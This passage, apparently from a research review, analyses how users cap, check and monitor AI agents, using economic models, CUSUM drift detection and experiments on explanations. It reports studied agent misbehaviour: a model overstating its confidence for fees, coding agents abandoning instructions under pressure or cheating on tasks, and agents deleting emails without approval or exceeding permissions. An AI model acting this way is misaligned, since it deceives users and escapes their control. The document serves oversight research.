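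Some machines can also act directly on a concern for their reputation. In *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), a language model played an agent that earns a fee each time a user delegates to it, in the current round and in a later one. The model claimed confidence it lacked 12 to 16 percentage points more often when the current fee was large enough relative to the risk of losing the later one. This shows that a model given a reputation to protect will trade it against immediate gain, but not that deployed agents have this motive, because the experimenters supplied it.

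Users who read an agent's plan to stop a mistake therefore face little of the danger Prat describes. The danger is greater when the vendor trains or selects agents based on users' reactions to their plans. It is safer to use ratings that users give after they know the results.

### Setting a limit for an agent one is unsure about

Users can also limit what an agent may do, and the value of understanding then depends on the limit. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) work through an example in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, restated here in dollars. The right amount for an agent to spend on a task is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. The agent knows this amount but prefers to exceed it by a bias b, which the user does not know exactly. The user sets a spending cap. Her loss is the square of the difference between the amount spent and the right amount, measured in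 thousands of dollars.

Bergemann and colleagues call an agent better aligned if its average bias is lower, and more interpretable if the user is less uncertain about the bias, which they measure by its variance. Raising the cap slightly helps when the right amount lies above it, and hurts when the right amount lies below it by less than b. The two effects balance at

cap = 1 − √(average bias² + variance)

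Alignment and interpretability are thus substitutes in setting the cap. The cap is $800 both for an agent that always prefers to overspend by $200 and for one whose bias averages $160 with a standard deviation of $120. Asking the agent about its bias does not help, because a badly biased agent would give whichever answer got it the loosest cap.

Understanding an agent and checking it are complements in their value to the user, so improving one makes the other worth more. If an agent's bias may be either $0 or $200, with an average of $100, the user's loss under the best cap is 0.0154, compared with 0.0087 if the bias were certain to be $100. If the bias may be either $300 or $500, the loss is 0.0726, but it would be higher, at 0.0747, if the bias were certain to be $400. In general, more interpretability raises the loss when the average bias exceeds half the cap, because the cap limits the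 damage from an agent that turns out worse than average, while the user gets the full benefit of one that turns out better.

A user still benefits from finding out about a badly biased agent, as Blackwell's result implies. The comparison is between two agents, one with a predictable bias and one with an unpredictable bias of the same average size. If a user has the unpredictable agent and discovers which bias it has, she can set the cap at $700 or $500 accordingly, which lowers her expected loss from 0.0726 to 0.0687.

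The example is more useful for choosing an agent. Bergemann and colleagues describe a range of training methods in which a lower average bias comes with more uncertainty. A designer who will give the agent full discretion does best with an average bias of about $310 and a standard deviation of about $110. A designer who will set the best cap does best with an average bias of about $280 and a standard deviation of about $200. A user with an effective cap can therefore accept a less predictable agent in return for lower average bias.

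### When checking pays

Unlike a spending cap, which applies to every decision automatically, checking requires someone to look at decisions one by one. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models how much checking a sensible worker will do. In the model, the worker chooses what share of tasks to delegate to an AI and how much effort to put into checking each result. When a check reveals an error, the worker redoes the task by hand.

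With their main set of parameters, a success is worth 8 to the worker and a failure costs 6. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The AI costs nothing to run, and here doing a task by hand costs 2.5. Without checking, the choice is between

- doing the task oneself: 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2.0
- delegating it: 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1

The worker delegates even though the AI is wrong more often, because the saved effort outweighs the extra errors.

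Checking with effort s costs s and catches a share 1 − 1/(1 + 2as) of the AI's errors, where a is the worker's ability to detect them. Catching an error leads to a second attempt, which succeeds 75% of the time. A success in place of a failure is worth 14, so the attempt is worth 10.5 less the 2.5 it costs, or 8. Since the AI errs on 35% of tasks, the worker's yield is

3.1 + 2.8 × (share of errors caught) − s

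The first bit of effort catches errors at the rate 2a, so it is worth 5.6a per unit of cost. Checking is worthwhile only if a exceeds 1/5.6, or about 0.18. Above that, the best effort is s = (√(5.6a) − 1)/(2a), where the marginal gain equals the marginal cost. The firm's yields in the last column use the firm's own stakes.

| Worker's choice | Detection ability | Checking effort | Errors caught | Worker's yield | Firm's yield |
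|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | any | none | none | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Delegate, no checks | up to 0.18 | 0 | 0% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegate and check | 0.25 | 0.37 | 15% | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| Delegate and check | 0.5 | 0.67 | 40% | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| Delegate and check | 1 | 0.68 | 58% | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| Delegate and check | 2 | 0.59 | 70% | 4.5 | 9.3 |

Huang and colleagues let ability run from 0 to 1, so the last row extends their example. Their ability parameter covers anything that helps a worker spot errors. One can read it as a stand-in for understanding the algorithm, since someone who knows how it goes wrong knows where to look. This interpretation is not part of their model, but it makes Dowding and Taylor's claim more exact.

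On this reading, a little understanding can be worth nothing. A worker whose ability rises from 0 to 0.17 still doesn't check and still gets 3.1. Past the threshold, the gain per unit of ability is largest at first. Going from 0.18 to 1 adds about 0.9 to the yield, and going from 1 to 2 adds about 0.4.

Understanding can raise or lower the amount of monitoring a user should do. The best monitoring effort rises with ability until ability reaches about 0.7, then falls. A user who has just learned to recognize errors should check more than before, because checking has become worthwhile.

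An explanation may also change what a worker believes about the AI without making the worker better at catching its errors. Huang and colleagues extend the model to workers who misjudge the AI, and find that those who overestimate it delegate too much. In the example, a worker persuaded that the AI is right 85% of the time would check its work only if their ability were at least about 0.42. A worker with an ability of 0.4, who would otherwise have caught a third of the errors, would therefore check nothing. Similarly, the invoice clerk catches fewer errors after reading a plausible explanation. Only experiments can show where real users fall on this scale.

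### Abrupt switches, and a firm that loses when its worker gains

At a manual cost of 2.5, checking effort rises smoothly from zero as ability passes the threshold, but at a lower manual cost the behavior changes abruptly. Delegating without checks lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, which reduces the worker's expected payoff by 0.1 × 14 = 1.4. If the manual cost is above 1.4, the worker delegates regardless of the ability to check, and if it is below 1.4, only when checking is good enough to make up the difference.

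Suppose manual work lowers the worker's payoff by 1. The worker then gets 3.5 from working by hand and 3.1 from delegating without checking. With an ability just below 0.35, the worker does every task by hand. Just above it, the worker delegates every task and checks with an effort of about 0.75. The switch is abrupt because the worker's payoff is linear in the share of tasks delegated, so the best share is always none or all. Huang and colleagues show that the switch becomes gradual if each additional task is harder to delegate than the last. The change would probably be less sudden in a real office than in the model, but a small improvement in a tool could still change how people work quite a lot.

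The firm can lose when the worker switches from doing tasks by hand to delegating them without checking. In the model, the firm gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure, and bears only 30% of the worker's effort cost, for instance through pay. At a manual cost of 2.5, the worker saves 2.5 in effort and loses 1.4 through extra failures, for a net gain of 1.1. The firm saves only 0.75 and loses 0.1 × 26 = 2.6 through the same failures, so its yield falls from 6.75 to 4.9. The yield does not return to 6.75 until the worker's ability reaches about 0.37, roughly twice the level at which the worker starts to check.

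The worker here is both the AI's principal and the firm's agent. The worker has less at stake in each error than the firm does but does all the work of preventing it, so their incentives differ even though nobody in the example is lazy or mistaken.

A more able worker or a more accurate AI can lower the firm's yield. At a manual cost of 1, a worker whose ability rises past 0.35 starts to delegate, and the yield drops from 7.2 to about 7.0. A better AI can cause a larger drop. Suppose its success rate rises from 65% to 70%. A worker who is no good at checking used to do these tasks by hand, but now gets 3.8 from delegating without checking, compared with 3.5 by hand. The worker switches, and the firm's yield falls from 7.2 to 6.2. A firm that buys the better system and looks only at its accuracy would not expect this.

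One remedy is for the firm to pay people to check, which works only if it can observe their effort. When manual work costs 2.5, a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort lowers the minimum ability at which checking is worthwhile from 0.18 to about 0.14.

Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate the parameters, using data from one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without an AI's help. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 45% of cases when working alone and 40% when helped by the AI. The AI alone matched them in 37%. Its help cut the clinician's average time per case by about a third. Huang and colleagues infer from these figures that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. They present this estimate as an illustration of the method, and 38 cases from one person are too few for it to be more than that.

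### Deciding which reports to inspect

In this model the worker spends the same effort on every delegated task. A user can often do better by using the agent's own reports to choose which tasks to inspect. Economists have studied how to do this since Robert Townsend's 1979 model of costly state verification, in which an investor finances a project and cannot see what it earned unless she pays for an inspection. If she must decide by a fixed rule when to inspect, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. Suppose the borrower owes $40. The investor does not inspect if he pays it in full. If he says the project earned less than that, she inspects and takes whatever it earned.

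The rule works because every borrower who earned more than $40 pays the same amount, so none of them gains by lying about how much more they earned. Only a claim of low earnings reduces the payment, so only that claim needs checking. In general, the user should check the reports that would benefit an agent if they were false. For a borrower, those are reports of low earnings. An AI agent, or the company behind it, usually benefits when the user believes that a task went well, so the user should check its reports of success more closely.

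*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI providers. Besides the contract that inspects only short answers, the paper studies coding tasks in which the user runs two tests on the agent's work and may then run eight more. When tests are cheap, the best policy is to run the extra tests if the work passed both of the first two. When tests are more expensive, it is to run the extra ones only if the work failed both, and when they are more expensive still, it is never to run them. The best choice of what to inspect therefore depends on the cost of inspection as well as the agent's motives.

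A user can save money by inspecting answers at random, but the less often she inspects, the more she must promise to pay when an inspected answer is good. In a simple example, a good answer costs the provider 1 to produce and is worth 2 to the user, a bad answer costs nothing and is worthless, and only an inspection, which costs the user 1, can tell them apart. If she inspects every answer, she pays 1 for the answer and 1 for the inspection, which leaves her with nothing. If she inspects one answer in ten and pays 10 when it is good, the provider still earns 1 on average, and she keeps 0.9. If she inspects one in a hundred, she must promise 100 and keeps 0.99. She can always gain a little more by inspecting less often and promising more, but no real user can promise enormous payments for rare events, so Saig and colleagues call such contracts impractical.

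They make the model more realistic by adding rules, such as one that lets an inspection lower a payment but never raise it. Under that rule, random inspection gains her nothing in this example, because a provider who cheats keeps the payment unless caught, so if she halves the inspections she must double the payment on every answer. They prove that random checks still save money in some other cases, but the saving is limited.

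An agent may also propose an option and exaggerate its value. In *Delegation with Costly Inspection*, Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues (2025) show that neither searching alone nor relying on the agent's proposals guarantees the user any fixed share of the best achievable result. If each of 100 suppliers has a 1% chance of offering a bargain worth $1,000 and costs $10 to inspect, searching alone is worth no more than picking a supplier without inspection, about $10. This is because each inspection costs as much as it gains on average. If an agent can see all the offers, the user can ask it for one name and inspect only that supplier. There is a 63% chance that at least one bargain exists, so she nets about $624 on average, even if the agent is willing to lie.

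If inspections cost much more than the information they provide is worth, however, she should ignore the agent's proposal and pick the option that looks best on average. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that, if asking the agent is free, the better of these two policies always gets at least a third of what the best possible policy would, whatever the agent's preferences. The guarantee rises to half if every option costs the same to inspect.

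### Agents that overstate their confidence

The agent's own confidence is the easiest signal for a user to get when deciding what to check. Arghal and colleagues ask whether she can rely on it. In their model, the agent knows whether a task is likely to succeed and reports high or low confidence. The user then either pays the agent a fee to do the task or does it herself at a higher cost. The agent collects the fee even if it fails, and the user learns how good the agent is only from the tasks she delegates.

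They prove that always reporting honestly cannot be an equilibrium, meaning a pattern neither side would want to depart from. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck when a failure followed a confident one. The agent would then face no penalty for a false report, so it would make one. An agent with a reputation to lose may bluff less, but it will not stop. The more the user trusts it, the more it can bluff before a failure counts against it.

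Arghal and colleagues told the language model in their experiment its true chance of success on each task, so a false report could not result from misjudging its chances. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98% of those it would probably complete. If half of 100 tasks are hard, it would report high confidence on 77, including 28 it would probably fail. It would report low confidence on the other 23, only one of which is easy. A user who can make only a few checks should therefore check the confident reports, as Townsend's reasoning suggests, and can mostly trust the reports of low confidence.

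The same thing happened on real mathematics questions, where the model had to estimate its own chance of being correct. It was overconfident by about 10 percentage points when asked directly, and the game's incentives raised this to 19. Answers it rated at 90% or above were correct 87% of the time outside the game and 74% within it.

A user who takes the reports at face value loses 68% of the gain that an honest agent would have brought her. Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who knows exactly how the agent distorts its reports recovers only 29% of that loss, so she still forgoes nearly half of the possible gain. She can't recover the rest because she knows that some confident reports are false but not which ones.

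These calculations assume that the user reasons perfectly, and the result comes from a single model with two rounds. But real users reason less well, so they would benefit less from understanding than the user in the model does. To recover the rest of the loss, a user would have to inspect the work itself or find an agent with less to gain from exaggerating.

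## How drift is detected, and which correction to choose

An agent that serves its user well in spring may serve her badly by autumn. This growing gap between what the agent does and what the user wants is called drift. The models so far leave it out because they treat an agent's quality as fixed, assuming that an agent that gets 2% of invoices wrong this week will do the same next year. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 cases in which agents failed their users, and attributes 56 of them (8%) to behavior that shifted over repeated use. A good record makes later drift harder to notice because, as the paper also observes, users who expect an agent to behave as before stop checking some things and let it run unattended for longer.

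### Four sources of drift

The most obvious source of drift is a change in the agent. The vendor may install a new model, or the agent's memory and conversation history may change how the same model behaves.

The world can also change while the agent stays the same. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* gives the example of a widely used sepsis-prediction program, which produced more alerts early in the COVID-19 pandemic and probably disrupted care.

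Sometimes users change their goal partway through a session. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, calls these users "mind changers" and finds them in 4.6% of the sessions in which users left most of the coding to the agent.

Finally, a mismatch may exist from the start but appear only when new cases arrive. The film recommender that relied on flames had this fault on its first day, but nobody could see it until the catalogue changed. Restoring an earlier version would not help, because that version has the same fault.

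No single kind of monitoring is best for all four.

| What the user monitors | Agent changed | World changed | User changed | Old mismatch, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results on a fixed set of old tasks | Yes | No | No | No |
| Inputs, such as the mix of invoices | No | Yes | No | As a warning |
| Outputs, such as the share approved | Often | Often | No | Sometimes |
| Errors in a sample, by a written standard | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
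| The user's fresh opinion of a sample | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Monitoring inputs or outputs takes little work because nobody has to know the right answer. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a test that tracked whether each of several vendors' chest X-ray programs reported a finding more or less often than expected. The test adjusted only for age and sex, so a rise could mean that the program had changed or that the patients were sicker. Counting the errors in a sample of outputs avoids this ambiguity but takes more work. It also misses a change in the user's preferences if the checker keeps applying the old standard.

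### Adding up small signs

Suppose the firm with the invoice agent now lets it pay all 200 invoices a week immediately, because early payment earns discounts worth $800 a week. A clerk checks a random 50 afterwards, at a cost of about $67. Assume the checks are perfect but come too late to recover any money. At an error rate of 2%, the clerk finds an average of one error a week, which increases to three when the rate rises to 6%.

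One bad week is weak evidence that the clerk's error rate has risen. Even at the old rate, the clerk would make three or more errors in about 8% of weeks, so an alarm set at three would go off falsely about every 12 weeks. If the firm waited for six errors in one week, false alarms would be very rare, but it would take 12 weeks on average to notice a real rise.

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, instead adds up the evidence from week to week. Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, give the version for counts:

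Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Yₜ − k)

Here Yₜ is the number of errors found in week t, and the running total C starts at zero. The reference value k lies between the old average λ₀ and the new average λ₁ that the user wants to detect:

k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁/λ₀) = (3 − 1) / ln 3 ≈ 1.82

The alarm goes off when the total, C, exceeds a threshold h, here 5. At the old error rate, C tends to fall by 0.82 a week and keeps returning to zero. At the new rate, it tends to rise by 1.18 a week. If the clerk finds 3, 2, 4, 3 and 3 errors in successive weeks, C goes 1.18, 1.36, 3.54, 4.72, 5.90, and the alarm goes off in the fifth week, although no single week looked unusual.

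Dividing 5 by 1.18 gives a delay of a little over four weeks. The agent makes eight extra errors a week at $150 each, so by then the firm has lost about $5,100 more than it would have at the old rate. The exact average is somewhat worse, at 5.1 weeks and $6,200, because the total usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. The firm can change the delay by changing the threshold or the number of checks. (These figures treat the weekly counts as Poisson, the usual model for rare events.)

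| Checks | Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay | Extra loss before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 every week | 5 | 1,500 weeks | 5.1 weeks | $6,200 |
| 50 every week | 3 | 144 weeks | 3.3 weeks | $4,000 |
| 50 every other week | 5 | 3,000 weeks | 10.3 weeks | $12,300 |
| 50 every other week | 3 | 290 weeks | 6.7 weeks | $8,000 |

For one agent, a threshold of 5 looks too cautious because it gives a false alarm only once every 29 years. If real drift of this size happens once a year, lowering the threshold to 3 is worthwhile as long as a false alarm costs less than about $6,600 to investigate. A firm with a hundred such agents might prefer to stay at 5, since a threshold of 3 would give it a false alarm every week or two. Halving the checks saves about $1,700 a year but adds $6,200 to the cost of each drift, so it makes sense only if drift happens less than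 about once every three and a half years.

No better rule would shorten the delay much. Among all rules with the same average time between false alarms, CUSUM has the smallest worst-case average delay, as *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) explains. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives the limit, which holds when false alarms are rare:

delay ≥ ln(time between false alarms) / information per observation

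In the invoice example, a week's checks provide about 1.3 units of information (3 ln 3 − 2), so making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 1.8 weeks of delay, which agrees with the table. If errors rise only to 4%, each week provides 0.39 units, and even a test designed for that smaller rise takes more than three times as long to detect it.

The user must also know the old error rate, and a new agent has little history to estimate it from. Heidema and colleagues simulated charts whose baseline came from a limited number of past periods, with true averages of 0.1, 1 and 10 events per period. In 40% to 60% of cases, false alarms came more often than the chart's design allowed. The chart also assumes that checks catch every error. A clerk who catches only a third of the errors will find one a week at an error rate of 6%, the same number a perfect checker would find at 2%. If the clerk becomes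 careless while the agent gets worse, the chart may show no change.

### Drift within one long task

Weekly samples suit an agent that makes many small, similar decisions. But language model agents also work for hours on a single task, and may depart from their instructions before anyone takes a sample.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made early measurements of drift in an agent that manages a simulated stock portfolio. Its instructions gave it one goal, such as maximizing profit, while news stories and emails put pressure on it to pursue another, such as cutting emissions. The drift score is the share of the budget the agent put into stocks that fitted its goal without this pressure, minus the share it put into them under pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. The four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when told simply to maximize profit.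 Telling them that profit was their "one and only goal" lowered drift significantly in every model.

Newer models do much better on the same test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found practically no drift over 30 rounds in any model except the old GPT-4o mini. But how well an agent resists drift depends on the pressure it faces. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents by giving them a standing instruction and then 12 requests, with code comments that argued against the instruction. GPT-5 mini, told to favor speed over repeated security checks, obeyed at first, but by the ninth request it violated the instruction in every run. Two other models rarely violated it. Many users would welcome extra security, but the result means that testing an agent on its first few tasks is not enough.

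Some failures are sudden. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reviews a test in which agents run a simulated vending machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered. A chart that adds up weekly errors would show such a collapse too late. An automatic stop when the cash balance falls below a set level would work better.

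A less noticeable kind of drift comes from how agents handle long histories. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window fills, the software replaces the history with a summary, which is called compaction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tracked three rules against cheating in a long programming task. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth about two. The two models with the largest context windows scored about the same however often compaction happened, so a user who judged them by their results would not have noticed the missing rules.

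They also studied 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Summaries are therefore most likely to drop the instructions that protect the user from side effects. Losing these instructions need not change what the agent does. In the programming task, cheating began before the first compaction, so the missing rules cannot explain why it started.

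Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, did find an effect on behavior. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but to wait for approval before deleting any. It deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. In their larger tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions, compared with 81% in the sessions that Salle and colleagues studied. Wang and colleagues used mostly smaller models and placed their instructions in very long histories, many combined from unrelated sessions. The 81% figure is therefore probably the better guide to everyday coding, though it still means that summaries drop about one instruction in five.

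### Seven ways to correct an agent

An alarm alerts the user to a problem but doesn't show how to correct it. The table lists the possible corrections, roughly from the least demanding and narrowest to the most demanding and far-reaching.

| Correction | What the user must know | Access needed | Who usually controls it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | That this decision is wrong | A way to block or reverse it | User | The agent repeats the error |
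| Instruct again | What she wants instead | The agent's instructions | User, within the employer's and vendor's rules | The agent forgets or ignores it |
| Narrow the authority | Which actions do the harm | Permissions and spending limits | User or employer | It also blocks useful work |
| Retrain | What right decisions look like, in many examples | The model and training data | Vendor | New errors appear elsewhere |
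| Roll back | That an older version did better | A saved copy of that version | Vendor | The world has changed since |
| Replace | That another agent would do better | A rival agent and portable data | User or employer | The new agent continues the old one's errors |
| Stop | That no agent is better than this one | An off switch and someone to do the work | User or employer | Nobody remembers how to do it |

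Overriding is the only correction that leaves the agent unchanged, so the user's effort grows with the number of errors. Instructing the agent again takes little more effort and, if it works, prevents the next error too. The evidence on whether it works is mixed.

When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction right after compaction, unapproved deletions fell from 30 sessions in 100 to 13 but did not stop. Results across tasks are similar. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models followed corrections in 19 later tasks, using corrections that users had given coding agents in real sessions.

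| What the agent had | Preferences respected |
|---|---|
| No record of the corrections | 31.6% |
| A memory tool that retrieves past corrections | 42.5% |
| All the corrections written out as rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules, with explicit checks during the work | 70.1% |

Agents often acknowledged a correction, or even repeated it in their plan, but then did not carry it out. Memory alone is therefore not enough, and something also has to check the work against the rule. Even with checks, the agents violated three in ten preferences.

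Getting an agent to follow a changed instruction can be harder than reminding it of an existing one. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes agents that act on an outdated fact or rule even when the current version is in the text they are given. In one test, Menon and colleagues replaced the goal in the agent's standing instructions after 15 rounds, without announcing the change in the conversation. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. A user whose preferences have changed should therefore say so explicitly and check the agent's next few decisions.

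*ContextEcho* (2026) tested models on 57 long coding sessions and found that they drifted away from their usual way of speaking as an assistant. A single intervention restored it in nearly all cases, and the effect did not detectably fade over the period tested. This is the most encouraging result, though it concerns an agent's manner more than its rules.

Narrowing the agent's authority works better than giving it instructions when software enforces the limit, because the limit then doesn't depend on the agent's memory. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), tasks in which an agent exceeded its permissions at least once had the same problem in 83% to 86% of repeated runs, so rerunning a task is unlikely to help. Permissions also need an end date. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* includes 28 cases in which users granted access for one purpose and agents later used it for others.

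Few users can retrain a model, but many agents now write lessons from experience into their own memory. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) warns against relying on this as a substitute for retraining. In one test, agents that kept rewriting their lessons reached 43.2% accuracy, while agents that kept the full records of past work reached 76.6%. Each rewrite starts from the previous one, so small mistakes build up. This is a reason for users to keep their original corrections and to be able to delete the lessons the agent draws from them.

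Replacing the agent may not remove the drift if the new agent takes over the old one's history. Menon and colleagues had newer models continue a portfolio that GPT-4o mini had managed badly. Several models that had resisted drift without this history continued it. Some recognized the right goal but did not fully pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered, and in a harder version of the test only GPT-5.1 did. Giving a new agent the original instructions and the current facts is probably safer than giving it its predecessor's full conversation.

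### Choosing between them

A correction is worth making if the future losses it prevents exceed its cost. For each option the user can estimate

net gain = p × s × w − c

where p is the chance that it works, s the weekly loss it would then stop, w the number of weeks it would be in effect, and c its full cost, including the cost of switching. She should choose the option with the largest net gain, and leave the agent alone if every option has a negative one. Losses that have already occurred do not count.

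Suppose the alarm has gone off at the invoice firm, which plans to change its whole accounting system in 26 weeks. The chances and most of the costs below are invented.

| Correction | Chance it works | Weekly loss stopped | Weeks in effect | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every invoice before payment, and override | Certain | $1,260 | 26 | $27,700 | $5,000 |
| Instruct again | 30% | $1,200 | 26 | $50 | $9,300 |
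| Let the agent pay only familiar suppliers | Certain | $600 | 26 | $5,200 | $10,400 |
| Roll back | 40% | $1,200 | 26 | $500 | $12,000 |
| Replace | 90% | $1,200 | 20 | $8,000 | $13,600 |

The first row uses the clerk from the original example, who catches 70% of errors for $267 a week, and adds the $800 in lost discounts. Stopping the agent would not save money. If people needed ten minutes per invoice, their work would cost $1,333 a week plus the lost discounts, more than the $1,800 a week that the agent's errors now cost.

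Replacement is the best choice only because the firm has 26 weeks left. With ten weeks left, the new agent would be in effect for only four of them, so switching would lose the firm about $3,700, while rolling back would still gain it about $4,300.

The firm can do better by instructing the agent again and checking all 200 invoices the following week before it commits to a correction. The clerk should find about four errors if the instruction worked and about 12 if it did not, in which case the firm can replace the agent. This plan is worth about $17,900, even though the instruction will probably fail, because finding out takes only a week. Success in that week does not guarantee that the correction will last, so the clerk should keep sampling.

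Finding the cause first is worth even more. The 40% chance that rolling back works assumes an even chance that the vendor's latest update caused the errors, and an 80% chance that rolling back fixes them if it did. For perhaps $400, the firm can rerun old invoices that the agent used to get right. If the agent now gets them wrong, it has changed, and rolling back is worth about $24,500. If it still gets them right, the firm replaces it as before. Testing first is worth about $18,600 on average, or $5,000 more than replacing the agent straight away.

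*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* similarly recommends that a hospital work with the developer, clinicians and statisticians to look for the root cause of an alarm before deciding whether to correct anything. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* adds that understanding the cause can keep users from retiring a useful tool too early. A small firm or a single subscriber rarely has such help, and may not even learn that the vendor has changed the model. Practitioners with more resources also struggle. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports repeated calls for guidance on methods.

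The formula weighs average losses, so it suits an agent whose errors are small and frequent. If the next error could empty the firm's account, the firm should stop the agent before looking for the cause.

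## Experiments on whether explanations help users catch errors

A user can correct an agent only after noticing that something is wrong, and Dowding and Taylor expect understanding to help users notice. In the invoice example, an explanation that halved the clerk's checking time was worth having only if he still caught at least 48% of the errors. Researchers first tested how people use explanations with programs that advise on a single decision, and more recently with agents that carry out whole tasks.

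These experiments measure whether people feel they understand a system, whether they can predict what it will do, and whether they catch its errors. These outcomes are easy to confuse, but only catching errors directly lowers the user's residual loss.

### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) measured all three. In four online experiments, they asked 3,800 people to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a pricing model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the model's formula. It added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and one version used six more features.

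The first experiment had 1,250 participants, each paid a flat $2.50. Those who saw a two-feature model with its formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. They were also slightly more confident in its predictions than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula. But on ordinary apartments they followed the predictions no more closely than that group did, although the model was more accurate than they were.

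The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. Repeating the experiment with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high produced the same result. Someone who knows the formula can predict the model's price exactly and still not notice that it is far too high.

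The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In another experiment, they showed half of the 800 participants a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These people corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. It also made no significant difference in an experiment with 1,000 people who wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. Both remedies made people look at the apartment without telling them anything about how the model worked.

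### Reasons that persuade

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations make people and an AI more accurate together than either is alone. The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Earlier studies had mostly used an AI much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people agree with it improved their scores. Bansal and colleagues instead chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. They also paid participants a bonus for each correct answer.

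Participants with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in a review or a short written argument about a logic question. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer were right 88% of the time, not a significant difference. Explanations also had no significant benefit on the other two tasks, even when a person had written them.

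On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. (On the book reviews, it helped by about 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could see those mistakes for themselves.) These effects may cancel out in the average accuracy, but the errors aren't equally expensive. If the invoice clerk approves a wrong invoice, the firm loses $150, whereas if he questions a correct one, it loses a few minutes. An explanation that makes him approve more of both could leave his accuracy unchanged and still cost the firm money.

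The logic questions show why such explanations mislead. One of the researchers wrote a plausible argument for each possible answer, right or wrong, in the same style, so a good argument was no evidence that the answer was correct. Participants who saw written explanations, with a counterargument whenever the AI was unsure, were no more accurate on these questions than those who saw only the AI's confidence, but more of them said its help was useful (63% compared with 45%).

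### Reasons that a user can check

Explanations did reduce errors in some experiments with mazes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 online participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path, either highlighted on the maze or written out as directions such as "left, up, right". Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

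The researchers measured overreliance, meaning the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest ones, 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. The written directions contained the same information, but following them through a large maze takes almost as much work as solving it, and people who got them accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who got no explanation.

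In a small follow-up, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. This result has limited practical use, because software that can detect the crossing could reject the path itself. The ordinary highlighted path is a better model of what a real system could offer, but it always contained a visible error when the answer was wrong, and most real explanations don't.

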